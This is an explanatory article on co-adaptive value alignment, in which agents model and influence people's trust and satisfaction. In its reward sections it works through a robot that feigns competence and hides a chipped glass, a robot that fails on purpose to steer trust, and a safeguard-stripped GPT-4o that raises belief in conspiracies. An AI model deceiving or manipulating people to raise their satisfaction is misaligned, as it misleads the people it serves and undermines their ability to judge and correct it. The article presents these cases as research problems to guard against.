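# Co-adaptive value alignment between people and AI agents in multi-agent systems

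## Why a person's values are a moving target for an AI agent

Value alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to act in keeping with what people value. Most methods treat those values as fixed and try to discover them. Co-adaptive value alignment instead assumes that people's values change as they deal with an agent, partly because of what the agent does. The name comes from a group at the University of Texas at Austin. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) presents the problem to researchers in multi-agent systems. It is a "blue sky" paper, a short proposal that aims more to open a line of work than to report results.

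One example is Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code for its users. It was originally set up to wait for the user's approval before each action, though users could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the assistant starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with less checking beforehand and more stepping in when something looks wrong.

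These figures do not prove that the assistant changed anyone. Some users were probably setting up the product to suit preferences they already had, as Anthropic concedes, and people who last 750 sessions may have been readier to delegate from the start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run in an automatic mode from 14 August 2026, so a new user's early sessions no longer show how much freedom that person would have chosen to give the assistant. Still, the pattern is familiar. A programmer who at first asked for one function at a time and read every line later hands over whole features. An assistant that relied on the first month's requests would then keep asking for approvals the programmer no longer wants to give.

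In computer science, an agent repeatedly acts, observes what changed, updates its picture of the world and decides what to do next. A multi-agent system contains several such agents whose actions affect one another. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how the field came to count people among them. Older designs treated everyone else, human or machine, as part of the environment. An agent that works in a group with people also has to represent what the others believe and can do, and to model how humans make decisions, which often departs from maximising utility. Once the system represents a person as an actor with beliefs, designers can ask how the agent's actions affect those beliefs. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give another reason to use a multi-agent model. People's values differ and often clash, and a model of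 one agent serving one person cannot represent these conflicts.

### Values, preferences, trust and satisfaction

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the thing to align with. The review draws a workable distinction between the three. Values are the most general and abstract, people form goals from them in particular settings, and preferences rank particular options in light of both. Most of the papers take their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who described them as a system in which pursuing power or achievement tends to conflict with benevolence.

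One value can support opposite preferences. In Tzeng and Dignum's example, one person defends a polluting factory because jobs are good for the community, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. So an agent that has learned a person's choices has not yet learned their values, and those choices can change while the values stay the same.

Trust and satisfaction concern the person's interactions with the agent. Trust is the person's readiness to rely on it, and satisfaction is how well they think things are going, which depends heavily on what they expected. Tsoi and colleagues draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice, in which people feel outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. If two robots tidy the same number of rooms in a week, the one that improved from day to day will often please its owner more than the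 one that got worse. In the programmer's case, trust has probably risen, the preference has moved from approving each step to being left alone, and satisfaction could have risen or fallen. The approval figures give no evidence about whether the programmer cares more or less about security or achievement than a year ago.

The distinction also matters for the co-adaptive proposal. Tsoi and colleagues write about evolving values, but they model a mental state made up of things like trust, expectations, surprise and comfort, and use satisfaction as a proxy for all of them. An agent can raise satisfaction without serving anybody's values. For example, it could keep a user's expectations low and then exceed them, and the paper lists exceeding low expectations among the ways to please a user. An increase in satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of value alignment.

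McKinlay and colleagues describe alignment targets that move on several timescales. A care robot may need to switch priorities in the time it takes to roll from a patient's room to a nurse's station. A social media user may start out wanting entertainment and later decide to protect their mental health, so a feed that keeps entertaining them is no longer aligned with what they want. Whole societies also shift over centuries. Men once fought duels over honour, and people who still understand honour now express it differently. Only the social media example involves a change in a person's priorities. The care robot's setting changed, and in the duelling example people kept the value but gave up the practice.

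### The one-way picture

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of the alignment problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He compared learning machines to the talismans of folklore, which grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also described a bottle factory, set to maximize productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He warned that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they must make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The warning presupposes that people have such a purpose before the machine starts, and that the only danger is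 copying it badly.

Later methods are different ways of copying a person's values accurately. In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task and the agent infers the goal. In preference comparison, a person repeatedly picks the better of two attempts, and the agent fits a scoring function that agrees with the picks. A designer can also write the reward by hand, for example by assigning points for a clean floor. In each case, information flows from the person to the agent, which then optimises a fixed objective. Tsoi and colleagues call this unidirectional, and they apply the same description when an engineer watches a trained agent misbehave, rewrites the reward and trains it again. The process repeats, but information flows into the agent each time, and the agent learns nothing about the engineer's state of mind.

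Treating a person's values as fixed has merits. A robot that has to clear one table this evening loses nothing by assuming that its owner's wishes are constant. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, also needs a fixed reward function for its problems to be well defined. Defenders of this view can also accept that people change and propose measuring their values again. McKinlay and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to regularly reassess what users want, though they leave open how often to do it and worry that it could compromise users' privacy and try their patience.

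Measuring a person's values again works well when something other than the agent changed them, such as an illness or a new job, but much less well when the agent caused the change. Suppose that over a year a feed has built up its user's appetite for short videos. A new measurement shows a strong preference for short videos, and the feed scores as well aligned. The measurement is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the system discovered the preference or produced it. Co-adaptive value alignment is mainly about this case. The concern extends to morals as well as tastes. McKinlay and colleagues cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor on "moral deskilling", the idea that long reliance on autonomous agents may wear down people's own morals, and report Vallor's conclusion that the risk is still poorly understood.

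### The vocabulary of decision models

Researchers reason about such effects using a sequential decision model called a Markov decision process. For a household robot that helps someone cook, the *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which pans are on the stove and how far the recipe has got. An *action* is anything the robot can do in that state, including waiting. The *transition* function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the robot lifts a pan, for example, the pan will probably end up on the counter and occasionally on the floor. The *reward* is a number that scores states and actions, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in any state. Solving the model means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

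The robot can see the pans but not the cook's trust, which is a *hidden state*. It has only *observations* that hint at that trust, such as a frown or a hand reaching out to take the pan back. The robot therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it cannot observe, and revises it as observations come in. Adding a hidden state makes the model a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP.

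A small calculation shows how a belief moves, using the interruption rates from Claude Code. Suppose a coding assistant gives even odds that its user is wary or trusting, and its designers have assumed that wary users interrupt 9% of turns and trusting users 5%. After one interruption the probability that the user is wary rises to

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.05}\approx 64\%.$$

But in the records, experienced users, who were more likely to auto-approve, also interrupted at a higher rate. If experience is any guide to trust, the designers have the two rates reversed, and after the same interruption the assistant should assign a 64% probability to its user being trusting. The updating rule is sound in both versions, but its result depends on what the designers assume an interruption means.

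In the one-way view, a person's values are part of the reward function and outside the state, so no action can change them. Tsoi and colleagues include the person's mental state as a hidden part of the state, so the transition function describes how the robot affects the cook as well as the pans.

### Neighbouring research programmes

Several other research programmes also give the person an active role. They differ from co-adaptive value alignment in what can change about the person, though a newcomer could easily confuse them with it.

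Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the closest mathematically. Plain inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is a good way to earn that reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this inference into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and robot's actions, and $\theta$ represents what the human cares about. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, and the robot has to infer it.

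In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Acting as if alone, the human makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea about $\theta$ and assumes it has watched an expert now estimates $\theta$ at about 0.75 on average. It makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by acting differently when a learner is watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstration is in general not part of the best joint policy.

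The person's behaviour adapts to the robot and the robot's belief adapts to the person, but $\theta$ stays fixed. However many paperclips the robot makes, the person's liking for them remains at 0.52. Because $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows and the robot does not, finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, and the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. A human whose tastes kept shifting would keep acquiring private information, which the proof does not allow for. The contrast with Tsoi and colleagues is limited, though, because they also keep the reward function itself fixed and let the mental state that feeds into it vary.

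Roboticists have used the word co-adaptation for some time, mainly to describe behaviour. *Co-adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation* (Ahlberg, Axelsson and colleagues, 2022) summarises a Swedish project on people and robots that adjust to one another. In one example, a robot must deliver packages between fixed points and, if possible, avoid an area where people sometimes walk, though the detour is much less efficient. A person uses a joystick to steer the robot through the edge of the area, which signals that they prefer a small trespass to the detour, and the system uses such input to learn a parameter for its planning. The person watches the result and may revise the plan. Their commands change, but the system treats their tolerance for trespass as a fixed value to estimate. Tsoi and colleagues cite this review as an example of behavioural adaptation, which is slightly unfair because the review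 also devotes a section to trust.

The joystick also serves to illustrate shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine steer one device together. The robot's control signal is

$$u = u_r + \kappa(d)\,u_h,$$

its own command $u_r$ plus the human's command $u_h$, with a weight $\kappa$ that depends on the distance $d$ to the nearest unsafe region. Far from danger $\kappa$ is 1 and the human's command passes in full. It shrinks as the device approaches the region and reaches 0 at a set distance, where the human's command no longer counts. Work on shared autonomy lets the person's input vary from moment to moment and often has the machine guess at the intention behind it. The intention itself normally stays constant for the length of the task.

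Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of joining a team without rehearsal, as in a pick-up football match. Peter Stone, a co-author of the co-adaptive proposal, set out the problem in 2010 with Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein. The newcomer has to infer what its teammates know and intend, and in later work it also acts to lead a teammate towards better play. Such an agent deliberately influences its partner's next moves and expectations, but the team's objective stays the same.

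The remaining related research programme comes from human-computer interaction. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and paired the usual task, aligning AI to humans, with "aligning humans to AI", which covers how people adjust their thinking and conduct to AI systems by learning to understand them, criticise them and work with them. A person's knowledge, skills and habits can all change, and so, as Shen and colleagues stress, can their values and preferences. The framework holds none of these formally fixed, because it organises research and contains no decision model. It therefore leaves open how to measure bidirectional alignment, which *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) still lists among the questions for a workshop. The programme also differs from that of Tsoi and colleagues over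 who brings about change in the person. Shen and colleagues want people to have the means to question and correct AI systems, whereas in the design that Tsoi and colleagues propose, the agent chooses actions for their effect on the user's mental state.

### Three research problems

An agent that chooses actions this way first needs a model of a mental state it cannot see. It builds that model from cues such as spoken feedback, posture and interruptions, and a cue can mean the opposite of what the agent's designers assumed.

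Researchers also need a way to evaluate the agent's influence on values. They can ask about trust or satisfaction at the end of a session, but a shift in values shows up slowly, amid many other influences on the person's life. To attribute the shift to the agent, researchers must estimate how the person's values would have developed without the agent.

The last problem is how to build safeguards into the system's architecture. An agent that can repair a user's trust after a mistake can use the same skill to win trust it does not deserve. Tsoi and colleagues argue that this danger exists whether or not anyone models it, and that protecting against it requires modelling it, because a designer can cap how fast an agent shifts a user's trust only if the system represents trust. That representation also lets the agent plan around the user's trust, which makes the cap more urgent. So far they have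 proposed such limits but left building them to future work.

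## Co-adaptation written as a decision problem

Tsoi and colleagues model co-adaptation from the agent's side as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The formulation is mostly standard, with the person's mental state as the hidden part, but it scores each moment with two numbers that the paper never adds together.

The full model is the tuple

$$\langle S, A, O, T, Z, R, \gamma\rangle.$$

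The sets $S$, $A$ and $O$ contain the possible states, actions and observations, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the transition function and $R$ is the reward. $Z(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is weighted by $\gamma^t$.

### The state and how it changes

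Every state is a pair, $s=(e,p)$. The task state $e$ covers what the agent can see of the task, such as where the pans are and how far the recipe has got. The internal state $p$ is the person's mental state, including trust, expectations and satisfaction. "Adaptation" here means only a change in $p$, and Tsoi and colleagues expect changes in the person's behaviour to follow from it.

The transition function splits in the same way:

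$$P(e_{t+1}\mid e_t,a_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(p_{t+1}\mid p_t,a_t,e_t,o_t).$$

The left-hand term describes how the physical state of the kitchen changes. The right-hand term describes how the cook's mental state changes, given their previous mental state, the robot's action and the situation in which the robot acted. A clumsy swing of the robot's arm can therefore reduce the cook's trust more over a hot stove than over an empty counter.

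The $o_t$ in the right-hand term is slightly out of place, because in a POMDP the next state depends only on the current state and action. Tsoi and colleagues say the term covers "the agent's actions and outcomes", so $o_t$ seems to represent outcomes the person has seen. Storing the latest observation in the state would fix this.

A more serious gap is that $p$ does not appear in the left-hand term, so nothing the person feels or does affects $e$. A cook who stops trusting the robot becomes less satisfied but cannot take the pan out of its gripper. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a close forerunner, includes this link. It also treats trust as the hidden part of a POMDP, but the person decides whether to stop the robot, with a probability that depends on trust, and stopping it changes what happens to the object.

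The agent sees $e$ completely. About $p$ it gets only cues, which can include a person's passivity in a shared task, and $Z$ records how likely each cue is under each mental state. Learning $Z$ from data is a problem in its own right, and the model works with any method of sensing. Given $Z$, the agent revises its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\eta\,Z(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

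The sum gives the probability of each state after the action but before the new cue. $Z$ then gives more weight to states that make the cue likely, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### Waiting, expectations and history

The set of actions includes doing nothing, which also affects $p$. In a one-way model, waiting looks like a safe default because it leaves the person's values unchanged. Here, a robot that stands by while the cook struggles with a heavy pot is probably losing the cook's trust. Tsoi and colleagues give the erosion of trust over time as their example of the effects of passivity.

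*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) gives this some support. In an online experiment, 100 people labelled facial expressions with a partner presented as an AI, a robot or a human. Before each item, the partner announced how long it would take, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant chose which of them should answer. Longer waits were associated with lower trust (a standardised coefficient of −0.73) and fewer decisions to let the partner answer (−0.72). The effects were in the same direction but weaker when 19 students worked with a small physical robot (−0.26 and −0.39). The online participants never saw their partner's answers, so they had little except speed to judge it by.

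Although a delay before answering differs from doing nothing, the result complicates one of Tsoi and colleagues' examples, an agent that slows down to rebuild a user's trust. If slowness alone reduces trust, whatever the agent does with the extra time, such as explaining its movements, has to raise trust by more than the delay lowers it.

Satisfaction also depends on what came before, so the model includes expectations in $p$. The two tidying robots, one improving and one getting worse, show the effect. Suppose each day's satisfaction is the number of rooms tidied minus the number the owner expected, with shortfalls counting double as a crude form of loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The owner expects three rooms on the first day, and afterwards expects whatever the robot managed the day before. A robot that tidies two, three and then four rooms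 scores $-2+1+1=0$. One that tidies four, three and then two scores $1-2-2=-3$. Both tidied nine rooms, and a reward that depended only on the rooms would be the same for both.

The formula stayed the same throughout that example, and the state needed only one number, the current expectation, to capture everything relevant about the past. A real person's history with a machine will be harder to summarize, and the agent cannot take into account any part of it that the designers leave out of $p$.

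### The Spot study

To check that a robot's actions can change $p$ at all, Tsoi and colleagues ran a preliminary case study with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Students took turns driving the robot and watching others drive it. Each driver steered by remote control to a set goal, among fixed and moving obstacles. The researchers told drivers to navigate safely in either a "competent" or an "incompetent" manner, and let them decide what those words meant. Observers did not know which instruction the driver had received. The rank correlation between instructed and perceived competence was 0.69 among observers and 0.78 among drivers.

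The observers' correlation is more informative than the drivers', since the drivers knew what they were trying to do. The reported degrees of freedom imply about 251 ratings from observers and 126 from drivers, but the paper does not give the number of students or the rating scale. If a dozen students each rated some twenty runs, the ratings are not independent, and the very small p-values overstate the certainty. Even so, a correlation of 0.69 among observers who did not know the instruction is hard to attribute to chance.

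So the study supports one link in the model, that the way a robot moves affects how competent people think it is. It leaves most of the mental-dynamics term untested, because that term describes a change from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, and the reported analysis relates the instruction to a rating with no earlier mental state for comparison. The study also provides no evidence about values, because an observer can correctly call a badly driven robot incompetent without any change in what they care about.

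The drivers in the incompetent condition could presumably have done better, but they acted incompetent, and the observers rated them accordingly. The study is therefore a small, unintended example of people deliberately shaping how others judge them, which becomes a problem once an agent has a reason to do the same.

### Two rewards

The reason comes from the reward, which is a vector with two components:

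$$R(e,p,a)=\langle r_{\text{task}}(e,a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a)\rangle.$$

The task component measures progress on the job. The satisfaction component may reward high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprise, depending on the setting. A policy $\pi$, which picks an action for each belief, therefore has a value made of two numbers:

$$V^{\pi}(b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;b_0=b,\pi\right].$$

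When policies are evaluated on both task reward and satisfaction, one policy clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Usually several policies are unbeaten, and choosing among them requires judging how much task reward to give up for satisfaction. The simplest way to express that judgement is a weight $w$, with the agent maximising $r_{\text{task}}+w\,r_{\text{sat}}$.

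An invented example shows the machinery at work. A robot is about to carry a tray of glasses, and it believes with probability 0.4 that its owner's trust is high. It can work fast, or it can work slowly and explain what it is doing. Working fast earns a task reward of 10. High trust then stays high with probability 0.8, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.1. Working slowly with an explanation earns 7, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6. The predicted probabilities of high trust are

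$$\text{fast: } 0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.1=0.38,\qquad \text{slow: } 0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.6=0.74.$$

The owner then gives a friendly cue, perhaps a nod. Owners with high trust nod with probability 0.8 and owners with low trust with probability 0.3. If the robot worked fast, its belief rises to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.38}{0.8\times0.38+0.3\times0.62}\approx0.62,$$

and if it worked slowly, the same calculation gives about 0.88.

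To choose between the two actions, let $w$ be the value of certain high trust, so that a predicted probability of 0.74 is worth $0.74w$. The formal model counts the benefit of trust at the next step, but this example counts it immediately, without a discount. The slow action, which includes the explanation, is better when $7+0.74w$ exceeds $10+0.38w$. This happens when $w$ is above about 8.3, which is nearly as much as the 10 that the fast job is worth.

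The nod comes too late to affect that choice, but it matters for the next one because an explanation does far more for an owner with low trust than for one whose trust is already high. If $w$ is 10 and the robot looks one step ahead each time, it begins by explaining. If the owner nods, the belief is 0.88 and the break-even weight for a second explanation rises to about 15.7, so the robot switches to working fast. If the owner doesn't nod, the belief falls to about 0.45 and the break-even weight is about 8.7, so the robot explains again. The robot's tendency to explain until the owner seems comfortable follows from the belief and the two rewards, without anyone programming it as a rule.

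The case for explaining is stronger when the robot plans further ahead. The probability of high trust settles at one third if the robot always works fast and at about 0.92 if it always explains. Over a long run, always explaining is better than always working fast once $w$ is above about 5.1.

### Influential inseparability

The robot's third option is to feign competence. It works at nearly full speed, gives a confident commentary that barely reflects its reliability, and hides the glass it chipped. The task reward is 9. High trust stays high with probability 0.95, as with the honest explanation, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.9.

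| Action | Task reward | Predicted high trust | Total if $w=1$ | Total if $w=5$ | Total if $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.38 | 10.38 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Slow and explained | 7 | 0.74 | 7.74 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Feign competence | 9 | 0.92 | 9.92 | 13.6 | 18.2 |

Feigning scores higher than the honest explanation on both components, so no $w$ of zero or more makes the robot choose the explanation. When $w$ is below about 1.85, the weight on trust is too low to make feigning worthwhile, and the robot simply works fast. A designer might raise $w$ out of concern for the owner, but raising it past this threshold makes the robot deceptive.

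Tsoi and colleagues call the general problem influential inseparability: an agent that can influence a person's mental state for the better must also be able to use the same mechanism for the worse. In the example, that mechanism is the robot's ability to change trust through its words and behaviour. The numbers are invented, and different numbers would favour honesty. If owners usually found the chipped glass, feigning would lose trust over a longer run. But a designer who relies on this is assuming that people will detect the deception.

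Tsoi and colleagues list rewarding accurate expectations as one possibility for the satisfaction component. An owner's trust would then count only as far as the robot deserved it, so the robot would have much less to gain from feigning. This requires the model to represent both the robot's actual reliability and the owner's estimate of it. Tsoi and colleagues also propose limiting how fast the agent may change trust. That limit would stop this particular deception, which raises trust faster than the explanation does, but it would also stop an honest action that worked as quickly.

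In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers instructed the model to argue against it, and rose by 13.6 points when they instructed the model to argue for it. Participants also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more collaborative, and their trust in generative AI rose more after talking to it. An agent that measured satisfaction by those ratings would have learned to prefer misleading people.

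The same series of experiments suggests that requiring accurate arguments can partly address this problem. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise was 4.6 points, while arguments against the theory worked about as well as before. Such a rule can therefore weaken harmful persuasion much more than helpful persuasion, but it did not remove the harm. Belief still rose when only about 6% of the checked claims for the conspiracies were plainly false, which suggests that a selection of mostly true statements can also mislead.

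### What satisfaction leaves out

The model may not capture a change in an owner's values even if it measures their satisfaction. Suppose that over a year with the robot, an owner comes to care less about security and more about achievement. The owner might be equally satisfied before and after the change. Neither component of $R$ measures security or achievement, and nothing in $p$, as described, would record the shift.

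*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts values directly into the reward. Its reward is also a vector, but each component stands for a separate value, and a set of weights describes how much a particular agent cares about each. Two people who agree on what security means can then differ in the weight they give it. For co-adaptation, those weights would have to become part of $p$ so that the agent's actions could change them. A change in values would then be visible as a change in the weights, even if satisfaction stayed the same.

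Tsoi and colleagues accept that their reward simplifies what people want, and they list models of "value drift", meaning long-term changes in people's preferences, as future work. That is reasonable for a short proposal, but it means the equations so far describe how to manage a person's satisfaction and do not yet include the values mentioned in the paper's title.

### Who sets the weight

The result in the example depended on $w$, but Tsoi and colleagues don't give a value for it or say how to find one. They say that the agent's policy must come from a set of possibly optimal policies and balance efficiency now against the relationship later.

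*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes a reasonable case for leaving the weight open. It argues that an engineer who fixes the weights in advance must guess both what the users want and how the weights will affect behaviour. Doubling the weight on an objective need not double how much of it the system delivers. The paper instead recommends computing the set of good policies and showing the trade-offs to the people affected. The robot's owner could then choose between a fast job with a 38% chance of high trust and a slower one with a 74% chance, without needing to know the break-even weight.

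Hayes and colleagues also note that people change their minds about trade-offs, and that a system with several policies ready can switch without retraining. They treat the change of mind as coming from outside the decision problem, but a co-adaptive agent may cause it. After six months of fast, silent service, an owner might stop asking for explanations, and the agent would then be following a choice it had helped produce.

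Some working systems settle the matter by design. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a self-driving car that has to merge repeatedly in front of the same human driver. The controller treats safety and completing the merge as constraints, and effectively discards any plan that is too likely to violate them. Among the remaining plans, a parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between influence over the driver ($\beta=1$) and the driver's trust ($\beta=0$). One version switches between these extremes. It prioritizes influence when fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded, or when the driver seems to expect the car to give way. The rule is clear, but the engineers chose it, and it responds to the car's success rather than to anything the driver asked for.

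Chen and colleagues avoid the weight. Their robot gets reward only for the task, which is to clear bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. It gets 3 for moving the glass successfully, −9 for breaking it, and 0 for any object if the person steps in. A distrustful person steps in more often, so trust affects the task reward and the model can calculate its value. The robot learns to start with the bottles and leave the glass until last. Compared with a robot that ignored trust and went for the glass first, this cut interventions on the glass by 31% among 201 people online and by 71% among 20 people with a physical robot.

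That worth can be negative. If the robot will drop the glass nine times out of ten, letting it try loses the team 7.8 points on average, and the team does better if the person steps in. Chen and colleagues computed the best policy for a case like this, with a robot that could also fail on purpose. The robot first reaches for the can to test whether the person trusts it. If the person lets it proceed, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person no longer trusts it and takes over when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust.

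This is good evidence that more trust is not always better. It also complicates the link between honesty and accurate beliefs, because the robot stages a failure so that the person will correctly believe it should not handle the glass. Finally, it shows why the reward gives weight to satisfaction. Without that term, the person's state of mind matters only as far as it affects the dishes.

### A fixed rule for a changing person

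Tsoi and colleagues describe the agent's objective as dynamic because the score of an action varies with $p$, although the reward function itself is fixed. Commentary that pleases a nervous owner in the first week may irritate the same owner in the tenth, and the same reward function can cover both cases. Standard algorithms can also still be used with this formulation.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this approach, in which a designer includes the person's changing mental state in the problem's state and uses one reward function that depends on it. They prove that any rule for scoring a whole history of interaction can be written as an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward if the state stores the history. But they object that somebody still has to choose the rule, and so decide which judgement counts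 when a person would judge the same event differently at different times.

The most natural reading of $r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a)$ scores each moment by the person's judgment at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. In the example of the robot that feigns competence, the owner trusts the robot on Monday and is satisfied, so Monday scores well. On Friday the owner finds the chipped glass and is appalled at how Monday went. The model records Friday's low satisfaction but leaves Monday's score unchanged. A designer could instead let the better-informed owner re-score the earlier days, which the mathematics also allows. Tsoi and colleagues do not say which rule they would choose. The choice matters because under some rules the agent gains by changing the person who does the judging.

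### A person who plays back

Tsoi and colleagues call the person a "co-agent with hidden variables", but the tuple gives the person no actions, reward or policy. The person appears only through $T$ and $Z$, the functions that describe how the environment behaves. This formulation works as long as people respond to the robot in a stable way, however complicated, but fails when they work out what the robot is doing and change how they respond.

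Suppose the owner enjoys the robot's explanations and notices that it gives one whenever nobody nods. The owner then has a reason to stop nodding. If owners with high trust now nod with probability 0.3, the same as owners with low trust, the robot can't infer trust from nods, and a belief of 0.74 stays at 0.74. A robot that still assumes high-trust owners nod with probability 0.8 would draw confident but wrong conclusions. Chen and colleagues' staged failures have the same weakness. Their model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, but someone who has seen it drop bottles on purpose has no reason to take the next dropped bottle as a sign of clumsiness.

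Game theory offers models in which both sides choose. In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human picks actions partly for what they teach the robot. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved this kind of game using psychological models of how people teach. The human acts to be understood, and the robot interprets each action knowing that the human meant it to be informative. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, designed a helper that observes only the person's actions and never tries to infer the person's objective. They proved that repeated play converges to optimal behaviour for both, and also ran experiments with 80 human participants. All of these models treat the person as strategic but assume that what the person wants stays fixed, so they leave out the changing person that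 Tsoi and colleagues set out to describe.

A POMDP can recover some of the strategy if $p$ includes the person's beliefs about the robot. Mun and colleagues do this for their merging car by tracking how far the driver expects it to give way. Thirty people drove against three versions of the controller in a simulator, with 20 merges for each. When the car was transparent and accommodating, the drivers learned to exploit it and left it less and less room. The version that aimed for influence kept them yielding by being hard to predict, but their median ratings for trust and comfort were both 2 out of 7, against 5 for the accommodating car. The version that switched between the two held its place in traffic about as well as the influence version, with median ratings of 3 for trust and 4 for comfort.

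## How an agent can model a person's mental state

The self-driving car that merged repeatedly in front of the same driver had to track only how far the driver expected it to give way. A household robot or a coding assistant has more to track, and its designers face three easily confused tasks: choosing which mental variables to represent, estimating their current values, and predicting how each action will change them. Success at one does not carry over to the others. For example, a robot may recognise annoyance on its owner's face but be unable to predict whether an apology would reduce it.

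### Choosing the variables

Tsoi and colleagues draw on two traditions in psychology for describing a state of mind. The circumplex model of affect places every feeling on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. Appraisal theories explain an emotion by how the person evaluates an event, for example whether it helps or blocks their goal. The choice limits how a robot can use its estimate of a person's state. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so a robot that stores only the two scales can barely tell them apart, although a frightened owner probably wants it to back away and an angry one may want an explanation. An appraisal model can separate the two emotions, but then the robot has to know what the owner was trying to do.

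More variables help only if people's responses distinguish between them. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to rate a robot guide's competence, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. A single underlying factor explained 77% of the variation in the answers, so most people seem to have based all three ratings on one overall impression. A model can also have too few variables. Chen and colleagues represent trust in their table-clearing robot as one number, but they accept that separate numbers for its different functions might be more accurate. A person can trust a robot to carry bottles but not wine glasses.

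### Estimating the current state

Researchers usually score an agent's estimates against people's answers to questionnaires, which serve as the ground truth. The NASA-TLX, a standard form, measures how demanding a task felt, and others cover a robot's social qualities. Chen and colleagues used four questions from the trust researcher Bonnie Muir: how predictable the robot's behaviour is, how far the person can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. They averaged the answers to get a trust score from 1 to 7.

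Filling in a questionnaire interrupts the interaction it is meant to measure. People's answers can also differ from what they do. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Newman and colleagues that the preferences people state at the start of a session often diverge from their behavior during it, and then drift. An estimator trained on questionnaires therefore learns to predict questionnaire answers, which is useful but slightly different from predicting a person's next action.

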